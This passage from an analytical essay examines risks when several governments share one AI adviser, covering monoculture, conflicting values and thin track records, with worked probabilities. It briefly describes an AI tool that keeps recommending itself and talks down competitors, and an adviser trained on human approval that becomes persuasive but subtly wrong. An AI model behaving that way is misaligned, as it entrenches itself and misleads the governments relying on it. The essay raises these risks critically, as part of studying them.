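
A developer's influence may last longer than an attack, because it can persist across versions. If every version is too optimistic by 1, each approves the release worth −1 half the time. Even if a release requires two approvals in a row, the chance of a wrong release over ten versions is then 86%, compared with 18% without this bias. When the question is whether to slow AI development, the developer also has a direct stake in the answer. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that developers will be tempted to train away their models'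 concerns about AI, and a commenter on Dai's post worries that this might work.

Hedden and Raghavan point out an advantage of monoculture: investigators can trace a bad pattern to a single algorithm, whereas several algorithms interact in ways that are harder to untangle. Five governments that shared one adviser could pool their money and examine it far more thoroughly than any of them could examine an adviser of its own. But they would need a standard to test it against. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also warns of trust lock-in, in which a tool that people trust early keeps recommending itself and talking down competing tools. The governments might therefore find a bias and still have trouble replacing the adviser.

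### When value is not one number

In every calculation so far, a release has had the same value for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real values are seldom so easy to compare. A mosquito release might save lives in one country and damage fisheries in another, and two governments that agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether the release was worthwhile.

Suppose the release is worth +3 to one government and −1 to each of the other four, for a total of −1. If every government follows its own interest, the government that gains will release its mosquitoes even with perfect advice, so a shared adviser can't remove the problem by reducing error. Weitzman coins the word "gob" for something that is good for some people and bad for others, and he intends his voting rule for such cases.

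A shared adviser could also conceal the conflict. It has to weigh lives against fisheries to recommend anything, and five governments that accept its recommendation also accept its weights. Their agreement might look like a shared view of the facts when it reflects a value judgment that none of them made. The governments could reduce this risk by asking the adviser for a separate estimate of each effect and doing the weighing themselves.

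### Advice without a track record

Most practical remedies for monoculture assume that somebody eventually finds out who was right. An irreversible decision may produce only one result, and produce it too late for anyone to use.

Dai writes that AIs are hard to train in high-level strategy partly because feedback from reality is sparse or absent and training depends on human evaluations. Forethought contrasts forecasting, where a tool can build up a visible record, with conceptual research, where people may mistake a satisfying answer for a correct one. Training that rewards answers people find helpful could then produce an adviser that is very persuasive but subtly wrong. A commenter on Goldhaber's follow-up post asks whether anyone can make AI reliable in fields with little data without also making it much more capable in general. If not, building safe advisers would speed up the AI development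 that the advisers are supposed to warn about.

An adviser would need a long and relevant track record to meet the cost-weighted threshold. If a wrong release did 100 times as much harm as a wrong delay, a government should be 99% sure before acting. If an adviser had approved 20 steps and all of them had turned out well, as many as 14% of its approvals could still be mistakes, at a 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 approvals without a failure. Those cases would also have to resemble the new one, and past decisions that could be reversed may not.

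### The missing model

No published model appears to combine algorithmic monoculture with the unilateralist's curse. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning*, research on monoculture has moved from shared scoring rules to measures of exclusion and matching markets, and its main examples are employers and applicants. Bostrom and colleagues leave non-independent information out of their model of the curse. Li and Hai's work on voting by AI agents comes closest because it includes a rule that accepts a proposal after one approval, but they don't discuss actors whom nobody can stop.

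Connecting the two does not require difficult mathematics, and the tables in earlier sections do it for five governments with normally distributed errors. A fuller model would let actors choose their advisers, knowing that their rivals are choosing too. It would also need to let them wait for new versions, since a group that looks safe in a single decision can become unsafe over ten decisions. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish similarity that AI agents have by default from similarity they adopt because it benefits them, and a model of rival governments would need both. Two advisers might agree on a pause because they have the same blind spot, or because each expects the other to recommend one. Only in the second case would the agreement respond to a change in the rival's plans.
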